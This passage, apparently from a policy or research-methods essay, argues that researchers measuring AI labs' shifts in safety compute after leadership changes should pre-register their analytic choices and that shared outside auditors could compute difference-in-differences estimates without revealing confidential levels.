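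With so few labs, small choices can decide the result, as they did when adding one company to the comparison nearly tripled Meta's apparent improvement in its safety grades. Researchers should therefore publish their choices before anyone sees the figures. They should fix:

- what counts as safety work and as other research without revenue
- the date on which the new leaders took control of the safety budget, and any months of handover to leave out
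- the comparison labs and their order of exposure to each kind of shock
- whether to measure changes in percentage points or in proportion
- the expected direction of the effect, based on what both sets of leaders said beforehand
- the largest value of *M* that they would consider plausible

Labs will not give such data to competitors, and outsiders have no reason to trust figures that each lab calculates in its own way. The outside auditors that Google and five other companies have agreed to hire could solve both problems. An audit of safety controls doesn't have to cover how compute is divided, though, so the labs would need to add that to the auditors' job. If one firm audited several labs, or several firms used the same rules, they could apply the same definition to a random sample of computing jobs at each lab and check that nobody had relabeled older jobs. They could also match departures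 from one lab with arrivals at another, which no single lab can do from its own records.

The auditors wouldn't have to publish anyone's total compute or list of projects. Difference-in-differences uses only changes, so they could release just the number of percentage points each category gained or lost. Publishing the percent change as well would reveal the level, since a fall of 1 percentage point is a 12.5 percent fall only if the starting level was 8 percent. A lab that wanted to keep its level private could let the auditor run the agreed calculation on the confidential figures and release the estimate, the placebo results and the value of *M* at which the conclusion fails.
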